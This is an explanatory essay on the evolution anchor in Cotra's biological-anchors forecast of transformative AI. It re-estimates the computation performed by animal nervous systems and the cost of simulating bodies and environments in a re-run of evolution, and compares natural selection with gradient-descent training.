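# How much optimisation evolution did to produce human intelligence, and how to compare it with the training of AI

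## The evolutionary argument and the biological anchors forecast

The evolutionary argument in AI forecasting starts from the fact that natural selection, a process without foresight, produced human intelligence. If engineers can search at least as well as natural selection, they should need no more computation than it used to build a machine with human abilities. On that assumption, an estimate of the computation evolution used gives an upper limit on the computation engineers would need. The best-known estimate, about 10^41 FLOP, comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. One FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Critics have since argued that the estimate is too low, too high, or a count of the wrong thing.

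### The argument before it had a number

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the argument in 1976 by comparing intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane, and brains do the same for intelligence. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers put the argument as a short deduction. Its premises are that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means and that, if evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. He concluded that people probably can.

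Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two claims within that middle step. The first is that because a blind process solved the problem, it cannot be extremely hard, and clever people will find some way to solve it. The second is that computers will become fast enough to run an evolutionary algorithm with as much "cumulative optimization power" as natural selection had, and that doing so will give comparable results. This brute-force claim is empty without an estimate of that power. The first claim needs no such estimate, but it depends on separate evidence that engineers are good at finding shortcuts.

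In either form, the argument uses evolution to set an upper bound on difficulty. Shulman argues in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that knowing evolution can produce a feature limits how difficult the feature can be, and that it may be much easier for engineers. People achieved supersonic flight and nuclear fission with far fewer trials than evolution has had, because they could plan. However, the bound holds only if evolution's success was not a fluke. Our own existence doesn't show this, because any species able to ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, however unlikely that was.

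### Cotra's report

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how many FLOP the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, then projected when a developer could afford it. According to a guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, the efficiency of algorithms would double every two to three years, and spending on one training run would rise to at most 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Her median forecast was around 2050. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, considers that date no longer plausible, mainly because algorithms improved faster than she assumed.

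The required amount was hard to estimate because nobody had trained such a system. Cotra used the human brain, the one available example of general intelligence, to set the scale. She worked out six reasonable ways to do this, which she called biological anchors, and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be right.

| Anchor | What sets the amount | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
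| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to about age 32, scaled up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-scale network, feedback after about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-scale network, feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-scale network, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
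| Evolution | Activity of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that training would take more than any anchor suggests.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to reproduce. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second and takes 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) to reach its most productive age, it performs 10^24 FLOP in that time. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, to a median of 10^27, partly because the AI systems of 2020 already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. She then raised the median to 10^28 by giving less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford and that had not produced transformative AI.

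For the three neural network anchors she imagined a network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters), running at roughly ten times the computation of a human brain. The training cost is then a product:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation per subjective second, which is the amount of experience a human would take in during one second. Cotra's central value for F is 10^16. H is the effective horizon length, or how much experience the learner needs, on average, before one can tell whether a small change to the learner was an improvement. N is the number of these stretches of experience that training requires. Cotra wrote N as K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with a network's size. Her medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 implies an N of roughly 10^14,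 since 10^16 × (3 × 10^4 seconds) × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34. Lengthening the horizon from nine hours to a year multiplies the total by more than 1,000. Cotra named the horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

The genome anchor keeps a horizon of years but cuts the number of parameters from about 3 × 10^14 to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that natural selection searched over compact genomes that code for large brains, not directly over the brains' wiring.

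The evolution anchor takes its total directly from biology, without any of this machinery. It multiplies a rate of computation for all nervous systems by the time since neurons appeared. It assumes that human-designed algorithms are about as efficient as natural selection starting from a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other.

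### Why the largest anchor works as a ceiling

Few people who use the report think that training will require 10^41 FLOP. They use the figure as a soft upper limit. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" because a full rerun of natural selection ought to rediscover whatever is special about human brains. His follow-up, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, uses the same idea. The report projects that by 2100 it will be affordable to perform as many computations as all animals in history combined, and Karnofsky would be significantly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

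Cotra put about 90% on the compute in the evolution anchor, or less, being enough. She could see a case for 75%, but not for 50% or less. Part of her evidence was AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, whose training took about 10^23 FLOP. On her estimate, the world's nervous systems perform more than that every second. If machine learning were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably small and jellyfish-like. The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of machine learning, because AlphaStar had to master only one game, while those animals had to feed, grow and reproduce. But that bias would have to explain a very large gap, since her 10^41 FLOP for evolution is eighteen orders of magnitude more than AlphaStar's training took.

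The anchor also matters more to the forecast than its 10% weight suggests. When projecting dates, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if the true requirement was above the evolution anchor. Her method therefore covers requirements only up to 10^41, and an error in that figure would change the limit.

### Selection and training as search

Natural selection happens wherever individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants lead to more offspring than others. A variant's fitness is the average number of surviving offspring left by individuals that carry it. Small differences in fitness compound over generations. Suppose one fish in a thousand carries a variant that sharpens its eyesight, and fish with the variant leave 5% more offspring than the rest as a result. In the simplest model, where offspring always inherit the variant and chance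 plays no part, half the population carries it after about 140 generations.

One can describe evolution as a search process, a procedure that tries candidates, scores them and uses the scores to choose what to try next. The candidates are genomes, each trial is a life, and the score is the number of offspring. The next candidates are made from the parents' genes, reshuffled by sex in many species, with some new copying errors. The process has no goal. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would help, and the score measures reproduction, which intelligence increases only in some species and circumstances.

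Engineers train neural networks with a different search process, gradient descent. Here the candidate is a single setting of all the parameters. A trial consists of running the network on a batch of examples, and the score is the error it makes, usually written L. The computer then works out the gradient of L, a list with one entry per parameter that gives how steeply the error would rise if that parameter increased a little. Each parameter moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

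new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient of L)

Then the cycle repeats with another batch. Karnofsky describes training to lay readers as "a massive amount of trial-and-error", which is a fair description of the loop but omits the most important difference from natural selection, that a gradient gives every parameter its own correction at once. When one fish leaves more offspring than another, the outcome doesn't show which of its many genetic differences helped. Cotra assumes the benefit of gradients in her neural network anchors, but in her evolution anchor she assumes that engineers gain almost nothing from them. Much of the disagreement over whether 10^41 is a sensible ceiling or an absurdly high one is about the size of that benefit.

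### Three answers to "how much?"

The amount of optimisation evolution did could mean any of three quantities. The computation performed is the number of operations that organisms carried out over evolutionary history. The re-run computation is the number of operations a computer would need to repeat the process, including bodies and surroundings. The selection achieved is how narrowly the process picked its outcome from the alternatives, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates.

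Plant breeding shows how much the selection achieved, the computation performed and the computation needed for a re-run can differ. Suppose a breeder grows 1,000 plants and keeps seed only from the tallest. Picking one plant from 1,000 takes about ten halvings, so the selection achieved is about 10 bits. Plants have no neurons, so counting the computation in their nervous systems, as Cotra does for animals, gives zero. Including the breeder's brain, at 10^15 FLOP per second and ten seconds of attention per plant, raises the total to 10^19 FLOP. Repeating the process on a computer, by simulating each plant for a hundred days (about 10^7 seconds) at an assumed 10^15 FLOP per second, would take 10^25 FLOP. Tracking every molecule would take many orders of magnitude more, while a good formula for predicting height from genes would reduce the computation to almost nothing.

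The numbers can also change independently. If the breeder measures every plant but then chooses at random, the two resource totals stay the same while the selection for height falls to zero. Using a million plants instead of a thousand increases both totals a thousandfold but only doubles the selection, to 20 bits.

The literature does not always keep these quantities separate. Shulman and Bostrom's brute-force argument asks for the same optimisation power as natural selection had, which sounds like a measure of the selection achieved. But they estimate it by counting neurons and the operations needed to simulate them, because testing candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm. They treat the computation needed to simulate bodies and an environment separately, and note that evolution had a physically realistic world "for free". Cotra's anchor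 also mixes two quantities. Its figure of 10^41 estimates the computation performed by nervous systems, but it is persuasive as a ceiling because of the idea of re-running natural selection, and a rerun would also need computation to simulate the animals' environment.

The complaint that Cotra underestimated evolution could therefore mean three things. The first is that evolution performed more computation than she estimated, because there were more animals than she assumed or their neurons did more. Evidence about energy is relevant here, and it can suggest that her estimate was too high. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt converted the sunlight reaching Earth into FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain or body, and got ceilings of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40, both slightly below Cotra's figure. The second possible meaning is that re-running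 evolution would take more computation than she estimated, because a computer would also have to simulate weather, food, predators and growing bodies, perhaps using many times as much computation as the brains. That could be true even if Ahuja and Schmidt are right, since their ceiling applies only to what organisms computed.

If the complaint is about the amount of selection achieved, it means that human intelligence took more selection among alternatives than people had supposed, and the 10^41 figure could stay the same. Converting bits of selection into an amount of training compute also requires knowing how many operations a method uses per bit gained, and natural selection and gradient descent may differ in this by many orders of magnitude.

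## Counting the computation done by nervous systems

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is an estimate of the computation that animals' nervous systems performed between the first neurons and modern humans. She multiplied three numbers:

computation performed = seconds since the first neurons × animals alive at one time × FLOP/s per animal

Almost all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to the time when animals split from other organisms with complex cells, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16. She then assumed 10^21 animals alive at any time, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s:

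10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

The figures of 10^21 animals and 10^4 FLOP/s are both for nematodes, which are mostly microscopic roundworms. Somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today. At 10^4 FLOP/s each, 10^21 nematodes perform 10^25 FLOP every second. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24, so nematodes and humans now do about the same amount of computation. But humans were far rarer for most of the past, while Cotra thought it likely that the number of tiny animals had stayed similar. She therefore used the nematode to represent the average animal.

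The human share shrinks quickly further back in time. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the population before farming was fewer than 10^7 people, whose brains would have performed about 10^22 FLOP/s. Even 300,000 years at that rate adds up to only 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the total.

These inputs are rough. In another passage, Cotra used 3 × 10^24 FLOP per second for the world's nervous systems instead of 10^25, which suggests she didn't intend either figure to be accurate to within a factor of three.

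### How well the inputs hold up

The time since the first neurons is the most reliable input. Using 600 million years without rounding it to 10^16 seconds would nearly double the total. Ahuja and Schmidt restate the calculation with a start one billion years ago but still use 10^16 seconds, although a billion years is 3.2 × 10^16 seconds. Neither discrepancy matters much, because other inputs could be wrong by a factor of 100.

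Cotra relied on Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there* for the number of nematodes. The article, which describes its figures as amateur estimates, multiplies the number of nematodes under a square metre of productive land (10^5 to 10^8) by the area of such land (10^14 square metres), then assumes that the sea holds a similar number.

A 2019 census gives a much firmer figure for soils. *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*, by Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther, reports 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes in surface soils, with a margin of error of about 15%. *Biodiversity restated* lists an average of a million nematodes per square metre, which comes to 10^20 over the same area of land. The top of the range that Cotra used, 10^22, would require an average density a hundred times as high.

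The number of nematodes on the seabed is less certain. Reducing Suffering cites one estimate of 9 × 10^19 tiny animals there, mostly nematodes. It also reproduces a 2018 census of all life by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, which puts the world's nematodes at 10^21. Today's nematode population is therefore probably between 5 × 10^20 and 10^21, which would make Cotra's figure at most about double the true number.

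Nematodes are less representative of other small animals. Arthropods, the group that includes insects, mites and crustaceans, are rarer than nematodes but have bigger brains. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, estimate that soils hold about 10^19 arthropods, about 95% of them mites and springtails. Another 10^20 live in the sea, according to the 2018 census. Shulman and Bostrom report that a fruit fly has 10^5 neurons and most smaller insects have a few thousand. If mites and springtails resemble the smaller insects and the other 5% resemble fruit flies, a soil arthropod has about 10^4 neurons on average.

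The table below compares the groups. It assumes 1,000 neurons for a marine arthropod and 100 FLOP/s per arthropod neuron, which is between the values that Cotra's figures imply for worms and for people.

| Animals | Number alive | Neurons each | FLOP/s per neuron | Total FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nematodes | 10^21 | 300 | 33 | 10^25 |
| Soil arthropods | 10^19 | 10^4 | 100 | 10^25 |
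| Marine arthropods | 10^20 | 10^3 | 100 | 10^25 |
| Humans today | 7 × 10^9 | 10^11 | 10^4 | 7 × 10^24 |

On these assumptions, including arthropods triples the total for nematodes alone. But the arthropod figures are guesses, and a few hundred FLOP/s per neuron would be just as easy to defend. Cotra's method probably undercounts the computation done by animals as a whole, although her number of nematodes is about right.

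The weakest input is the 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm. This figure is based on *C. elegans*, a nematode whose complete wiring biologists have mapped. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,500 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. One operation per synapse per second gives 7,500 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^4. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) describes the same convention behind Cotra's figure for people, which counts one FLOP each time a synapse fires and assumes that a brain has about 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second.

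The convention fits the worm less well because most of its neurons respond with smooth changes in voltage rather than separate pulses, so there is no obvious event to count. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not how many arithmetic operations each connection is equivalent to. The very simple neuron models that Shulman and Bostrom cite need about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 3 × 10^5 FLOP/s for the whole worm. Using a model that reproduces the electrical behaviour of the cell membrane raises the estimate to about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s.

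The same problem affects estimates for people. Joseph Carlsmith's study of brain computation for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the method based on the brain's mechanisms, a factor of 100 on either side of 10^15. The nematode is no better understood in this respect, so a fair range for it is at least as wide as 10^2 to 10^6 FLOP/s.

The estimate applies today's populations to the whole 600 million years, but populations can't have been constant. Plants had barely begun to colonise the land during the first 100 million years or more, so the soils that now hold hundreds of billions of billions of nematodes did not exist. Because the total is a sum over time, though, smaller populations early in the period would have a limited effect. If there had been no soil nematodes for the first quarter of the period, the total would fall by less than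 a quarter. If all animals had been a hundred times rarer for the first half, it would fall by about half. The estimate would be ten times too high only if populations had been about ten times smaller for nearly the whole period. A boom would also have to be extreme to change the total much. One lasting a tenth of the period would need a hundred times today's population to raise the total about elevenfold.

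### Low, middle and high totals

Ahuja and Schmidt object that bounds on inputs like these are hard to set and sometimes arbitrary. Their objection applies here too, but a table at least shows which judgements matter most.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds since the first neurons | 1.6 × 10^16 | 1.9 × 10^16 | 3.2 × 10^16 |
| Average number of nematodes alive | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
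| FLOP/s per nematode | 10^2 | 10^4 | 10^6 |
| Multiplier to include other animals | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total FLOP** | **2 × 10^38** | **6 × 10^41** | **3 × 10^45** |

The middle total is six times Cotra's. Including arthropods triples the figure, and not rounding the time down nearly doubles it again.

The low and high totals are further apart than they need to be, because each requires all four inputs to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, one can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. In orders of magnitude, the errors are roughly 0.2 for time, 1 for the number of nematodes, 2 for FLOP/s and 0.5 for the multiplier:

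√(0.2² + 1² + 2² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.3

The estimate ranges from about 3 × 10^39 to 10^44 FLOP, a spread of 2.3 orders of magnitude on either side of the middle. Nearly all of this spread comes from uncertainty about how much a worm's nervous system computes. An exact count of the nematodes on Earth would narrow it only to about 2.1 orders of magnitude.

### Shulman and Bostrom's range

Eight years before Cotra's report, Shulman and Bostrom made a similar estimate by counting neurons. They started with 10^19 insects and gave each one a fruit fly's 10^5 neurons, a deliberately high figure. They then multiplied the total of 10^24 neurons by ten to include small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals. They estimated that a computer would need to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS to simulate 10^25 neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year. Bostrom repeated this estimate in his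 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

FLOPS here means operations per second, so the range is not directly comparable with 10^41 FLOP, which is a total. Multiplying the range by the 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives a total of about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Comparing 10^44 with 10^41 without this step understates the gap by more than seven orders of magnitude. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano avoided the problem by quoting Bostrom's estimate, loosely, as 10^30 to 10^40 FLOPS-years. One FLOPS-year is one operation per second sustained for a year.

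The low end also seems to contain an arithmetical slip. Simulating a billion years in one year means running a billion times faster than life, so 10^25 neurons require 10^34 FLOPS for every FLOP/s that one neuron needs. The cheapest models that Shulman and Bostrom mention need 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron. Their own inputs therefore give a minimum of 10^34 FLOPS, not 10^31. Corrected and converted, the estimate looks like this:

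| Type of model | FLOP/s per neuron | Total FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neurons | 10^3 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 × 10^6 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons divided into many separate segments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Every row uses the same number of neurons and years, so the difference of ten orders of magnitude comes entirely from the choice of neuron model. The rows also do not really measure the same thing. Simulating the currents through a cell membrane on a digital computer takes a lot of computation, but that doesn't mean the cell performs a million useful operations every second. The two most detailed models are suited to estimating what a faithful re-run would need, while the two simpler ones are more sensible for estimating the computation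 that nervous systems performed.

Cotra's 33 FLOP/s per worm neuron falls between those two. At that rate, the neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate would perform about 10^43 FLOP. This is a hundred times Cotra's total, because their estimate assumes about 30 times as many neurons as her nematodes have, running for about three times as long.

The newer counts suggest that their number of neurons on land is too high. Rosenberg and colleagues also estimate that there are about 10^19 animals, but most of these are mites and springtails, which are not insects and probably have much smaller brains than fruit flies. With the average of 10^4 neurons used above, the land total drops from 10^24 to 10^23. This correction would bring the two estimates closer together, to within about a factor of ten if the allowance for other animals shrinks in proportion.

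### Every animal, or only the human line?

Both estimates include animals outside the human line of descent. Cotra writes of the "average ancestor" and its "average population size", but her figure of 10^21 is the number of nematodes alive today. The nematode line separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and no single ancestral species is likely to have had nearly that many members.

Counting only the human line gives a far smaller number. Suppose that the species on it had 10^10 members on average, each performing 10^10 FLOP/s, the rate for ten million neurons with a thousand synapses each under Cotra's convention. Over 1.9 × 10^16 seconds they would perform 2 × 10^36 FLOP, about 50,000 times less than 10^41. Each assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, but closing the gap would take a combined error of about 50,000.

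A count of the computation done in the human line has to include animals that left no descendants, not only the direct ancestors of living people. Selection works by comparing individuals, so a fish that died young was as much a part of the search as its sister that bred. Similarly, an engineer who tests a thousand designs and keeps one has run a thousand tests.

Whether to include other species is less clear. Soil nematodes were part of the environment, along with predators, prey and parasites, rather than candidates in the search that led from early fish to humans. If the question is how much computation it takes to improve a nervous system along a path that is known to work, the count should cover only the human line. This count is useful for comparing natural selection with a training method, because a training run also follows one line of development.

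However, nobody could have picked out that line in advance. Even a hundred million years ago, there was no sign that intelligence would appear among primates rather than birds or octopuses. If evolution needed many branches so that one of them would succeed, the computation done in the unsuccessful branches counts too. An upper bound should therefore include all animals. This also avoids having to guess the population sizes of extinct species. Counting everything was reasonable for Cotra's purpose, as long as nobody also uses 10^41 as an estimate of the computation done along the path that led to humans.

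### What Cotra left out

Computation in living things can also be counted in units other than nerve activity. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) counts each making or breaking of a chemical bond as an operation, and *Why We Do Not Evolve Software* (2018) quotes a proposal to treat DNA as the biosphere's memory and the copying of genes into RNA as its processing. Either unit would include bacteria and plants, which have no neurons, and give a total that can't be compared with Cotra's.

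Cotra acknowledged that her estimate might be too low even under her own assumptions. Her count starts with the first neurons, so it omits the evolution of the cells and signals from which neurons developed. She also noted that for early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. If so, her count leaves out the larger part of the computation for the kind of animal that contributes most to her total.

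She did not estimate how much this would add. On the other hand, she believed that engineers could improve on evolution in fairly simple ways, such as using smaller populations, which was a reason to lower her estimate of the training requirement below 10^41. She kept it at 10^41 anyway, which she called "an easy fudge" to make up for what the count had missed. She also kept it there because lowering it by several orders of magnitude could have put it below the long-horizon neural network anchor, which was at 10^38. That would have been odd, because the evolution anchor is supposed to represent a world in which training methods are less efficient than gradient descent. A further reason was that she expected some machine learning researchers to argue that training would need substantially more computation than evolution performed.

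The fudge is hard to assess because neither the missing DNA nor the savings she ignored has an estimated size. Either could amount to one order of magnitude or ten. The fudge also combines a gap in the count of what happened in nature with a discount for what engineers could skip. An estimate of the computation evolution performed should fill the gap and ignore the discount. An estimate of the computation needed for training should include both as separate steps, so that a reader who disagrees with one can change it alone.

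The fudge affects only the centre of the distribution that Cotra used in her forecast. She gave the anchor a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, leaning towards lower values, because training might need more or less computation than evolution performed. Even if we treat the 2.3 orders of magnitude from the sensitivity table as a standard deviation too, combining it with her five gives only about 5.5. Better data on worms and insects would therefore do little to narrow the anchor, since most of its width comes from her uncertainty about how engineers compare with natural selection.

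## Adding bodies, genes and the environment

Even a perfect count of the computation in nervous systems would leave out much of what a re-run of evolution needs. Neurons respond to signals from the senses, and they affect an animal's survival mainly by controlling its body. To find out which animals leave the most offspring, a computer would also have to work out what each one touches and eats and what happens when it moves, none of which is included in Cotra's 10^41 FLOP.

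Nuño Sempere made this his main objection in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022). He compared evolution with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which can't be run without computing the state of the board as well as the program's choice of move. Sempere did not dispute Cotra's count of neurons, but he found the anchor much less convincing if 10^41 FLOP is too little to re-run evolution. He did not know how large the error was, but thought it might be many orders of magnitude. To settle the question, someone would have to find the least detailed world in which natural selection could produce intelligence, then estimate the computation needed to simulate it.

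Jennifer Lin made a similar criticism in *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022). As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, a re-run of evolution needs a complex environment that mimics Earth's over evolutionary time, simulated sense organs and limbs to connect brains to it, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored. Given the state of virtual reality, Lin did not expect the environment to delay AI development, but she thought it could account for a significant fraction of a re-run's computation. She did not quantify that fraction.

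### One shared world

Sempere's low reference point was Minecraft, a video game set in a world made of blocks. A computer with the recommended hardware performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. His high one was a simulation of the whole Earth, at the precision of current atmospheric models. Ahuja and Schmidt turned the comparison into totals by imagining the hardware running for Cotra's 10^16 seconds:

Minecraft: 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 5 × 10^27 FLOP

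Atmospheric model: 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 4 × 10^29 FLOP

Both totals are negligible beside 10^41. The second is probably too high even for that model, because it uses the supercomputer's peak speed and assumes the model runs no faster than real weather. The machine simulated a day in about 25 minutes, using roughly 4 × 10^16 FLOP. That is 5 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second, so simulating the atmosphere would take about as much computation as running Minecraft. Sempere also mentioned a newer weather supercomputer that performs 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Running it for the whole period would add 6 × 10^32 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of Cotra's total.

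However, these worlds contain almost nothing that would affect a small animal. Suppose an atmospheric model divides the land into squares ten kilometres wide. At a million nematodes per square metre, each square would hold 10^14 worms, all given the same weather. The model has no soil for them to move through, no bacteria for them to eat and no way for one worm to do better than its neighbour.

### Surroundings for every animal

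Suppose instead that each animal needs its own simulated body and surroundings, at a cost of e FLOP/s. With Cotra's figures for time, population and nervous systems, the total becomes:

total FLOP = 10^16 × 10^21 × (10^4 + e) = 10^37 × (10^4 + e)

If e is 100, the total rises by 1%, and if e is 10^4, it doubles. Above 10^4, the surroundings take most of the computation. An e of 10^8 gives a total of 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure. Using a computer running Minecraft for every animal would bring the total to 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

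Sempere quotes a rough scale from Misha Yagudin, who reviewed his post. On this scale, an extra 10% is within the model's precision, a tenfold increase is a mistake, and an increase by a factor of 10^10 is a disaster. In the formula, the increase is tenfold when e is about 10^5 FLOP/s and reaches a factor of 10^10 when e is about 10^14 FLOP/s.

Animals that live close together could share some of this computation. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so if the environment were given the same 10^25 FLOP/s that Cotra budgets for nervous systems, each square metre would get 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. That is one Minecraft computer for every 25 square metres, which might be enough for a deer. But a million nematodes under one square metre would get only 20,000 FLOP/s each. So whether Cotra's figure is slightly or enormously too low for a re-run depends mostly on how much detail the smallest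 animals need.

### What simulated worms and flies cost

The best evidence about e comes from projects that simulate whole animals. OpenWorm, which began in 2011, is a project to simulate *C. elegans*, the nematode on which Cotra based her estimate of 10^4 FLOP/s. Its body model has about 100,000 particles. Half represent the fluid inside the worm, 40,000 form the elastic body wall and the rest represent surfaces in the environment.

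*DD001*, the design document for this model (Palyanov and Khayrulin 2026), gives a time step of 20 microseconds, so one second of the worm's life takes 50,000 steps. A new version for Apple graphics chips takes about 2.7 milliseconds per step. If that speed holds for the full worm, a simulated second takes 135 seconds to compute. A basic chip of this type performs at most about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so a simulated second requires no more than about 4 × 10^14 FLOP.

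Even one operation per particle per step would require 5 × 10^9 FLOP per simulated second, which sets a lower limit. Each particle interacts with dozens of neighbours, and the program processes these interactions several times per step, so the true figure is probably at least a hundred times higher, or 5 × 10^11.

With that much computation, the simulated worm moves much like a real one, crawling at 0.13 to 0.15 millimetres per second, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for real worms. But the model has no realistic soil, bacterial food or obstacles, and the worm doesn't grow. *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which signals travelled from the simulated neurons to the muscles but no sensory signals came back, although the team was working on that. Natural selection could not operate on an animal that never feeds or reproduces, and adding those functions would take more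 computation.

Some simulated bodies need much less computation. Palyanov and Khayrulin describe BAAIWorm, a 2024 simulation by Zhao and colleagues, which divides the body into 3,341 elastic pieces and runs in real time at 30 frames per second. If updating each piece takes between 1,000 and 10,000 operations per frame, the body requires 10^8 to 10^9 FLOP/s. BAAIWorm saves computation by applying simple thrust and drag forces to the worm's surface, without simulating the fluid inside or around it. An older two-dimensional model is even simpler and represents the worm with about 150 variables. At ten operations per variable and a thousand steps per second, it would need 1.5 × 10^6 FLOP/s. It reproduces ordinary crawling, but the simulated worm can't roll or make the sharp turns that real worms use to change direction.

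| Simulated body | What it includes | Estimated e (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP with one for every animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-dimensional worm | 150 variables, drag forces | 10^6 | 10^43 |
| BAAIWorm | 3,341 elastic pieces, thrust and drag | 10^8 to 10^9 | 10^45 to 10^46 |
| OpenWorm | 100,000 particles, internal fluid | 5 × 10^11 to 4 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^48 to 4 × 10^51 |

These estimates are rough, but even the body that needs the least computation needs about a hundred times as much as Cotra allowed for the worm's nervous system.

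The same is probably true of insects. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* describes a simulated fly with 67 rigid parts and 102 degrees of freedom, which walks and flies under the control of an artificial neural network. If each simulation step takes a million operations and there are 5,000 steps per second, simulating the body would take 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s. A fly's 10^5 neurons perform only 10^7 FLOP/s, at the 100 FLOP/s per neuron assumed above for arthropods.

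Researchers built these models to reproduce real animals, which is a stricter standard than a re-run of evolution would have to meet. According to Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains*, a faithful simulated worm would have to behave like a real worm on a simulated plate of agar, react in the same way to a poke or a light, and keep behaving realistically over time. Evolution could have worked with worms that moved quite differently. A re-run needs a world with consistent rules, in which a better nervous system helps an animal leave more offspring. Simulating such a world might take less compute than simulating any body in the table.

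However, nobody has shown that a world simulated with so little computation would be rich enough. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that a single graphics processor can now simulate an insect-sized nervous system, but that researchers still do not routinely connect such simulations to bodies and interactive environments. Researchers have also not settled which biological details a faithful simulation needs. The available cases therefore show how much computation several levels of detail require, but not which level is enough for intelligence to evolve.

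### Counting genes and atoms

Some critics go further and question whether neurons should be the unit of counting at all, as the pseudonymous blogger Meandering Moose does in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. During a person's lifetime, brain activity changes the brain itself and usually makes it more capable, much as each training step improves a neural network, so it makes sense for Cotra's lifetime anchor to count that activity. Evolution, however, changes DNA. An animal's neural activity affects the next generation's DNA only by affecting how many offspring the animal leaves, and its heart, its digestion and the weather affect that number too. On this view, a count of evolution's computation should include all of them.

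Meandering Moose proposes simulating evolution at the level of molecules, and allows one operation per atom per second:

10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the essay gives its result as 10^70, although its factors multiply to 10^60. They also consider the factor of 10^6 arbitrary. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) puts the mass of all living things at about 2 × 10^12 tonnes, equal to that of 3 × 10^13 people weighing 70 kilograms each. Multiplying 10^10 people by 10^6 gives the equivalent of 10^16 people, which is more than 300 times the mass of all life on Earth.

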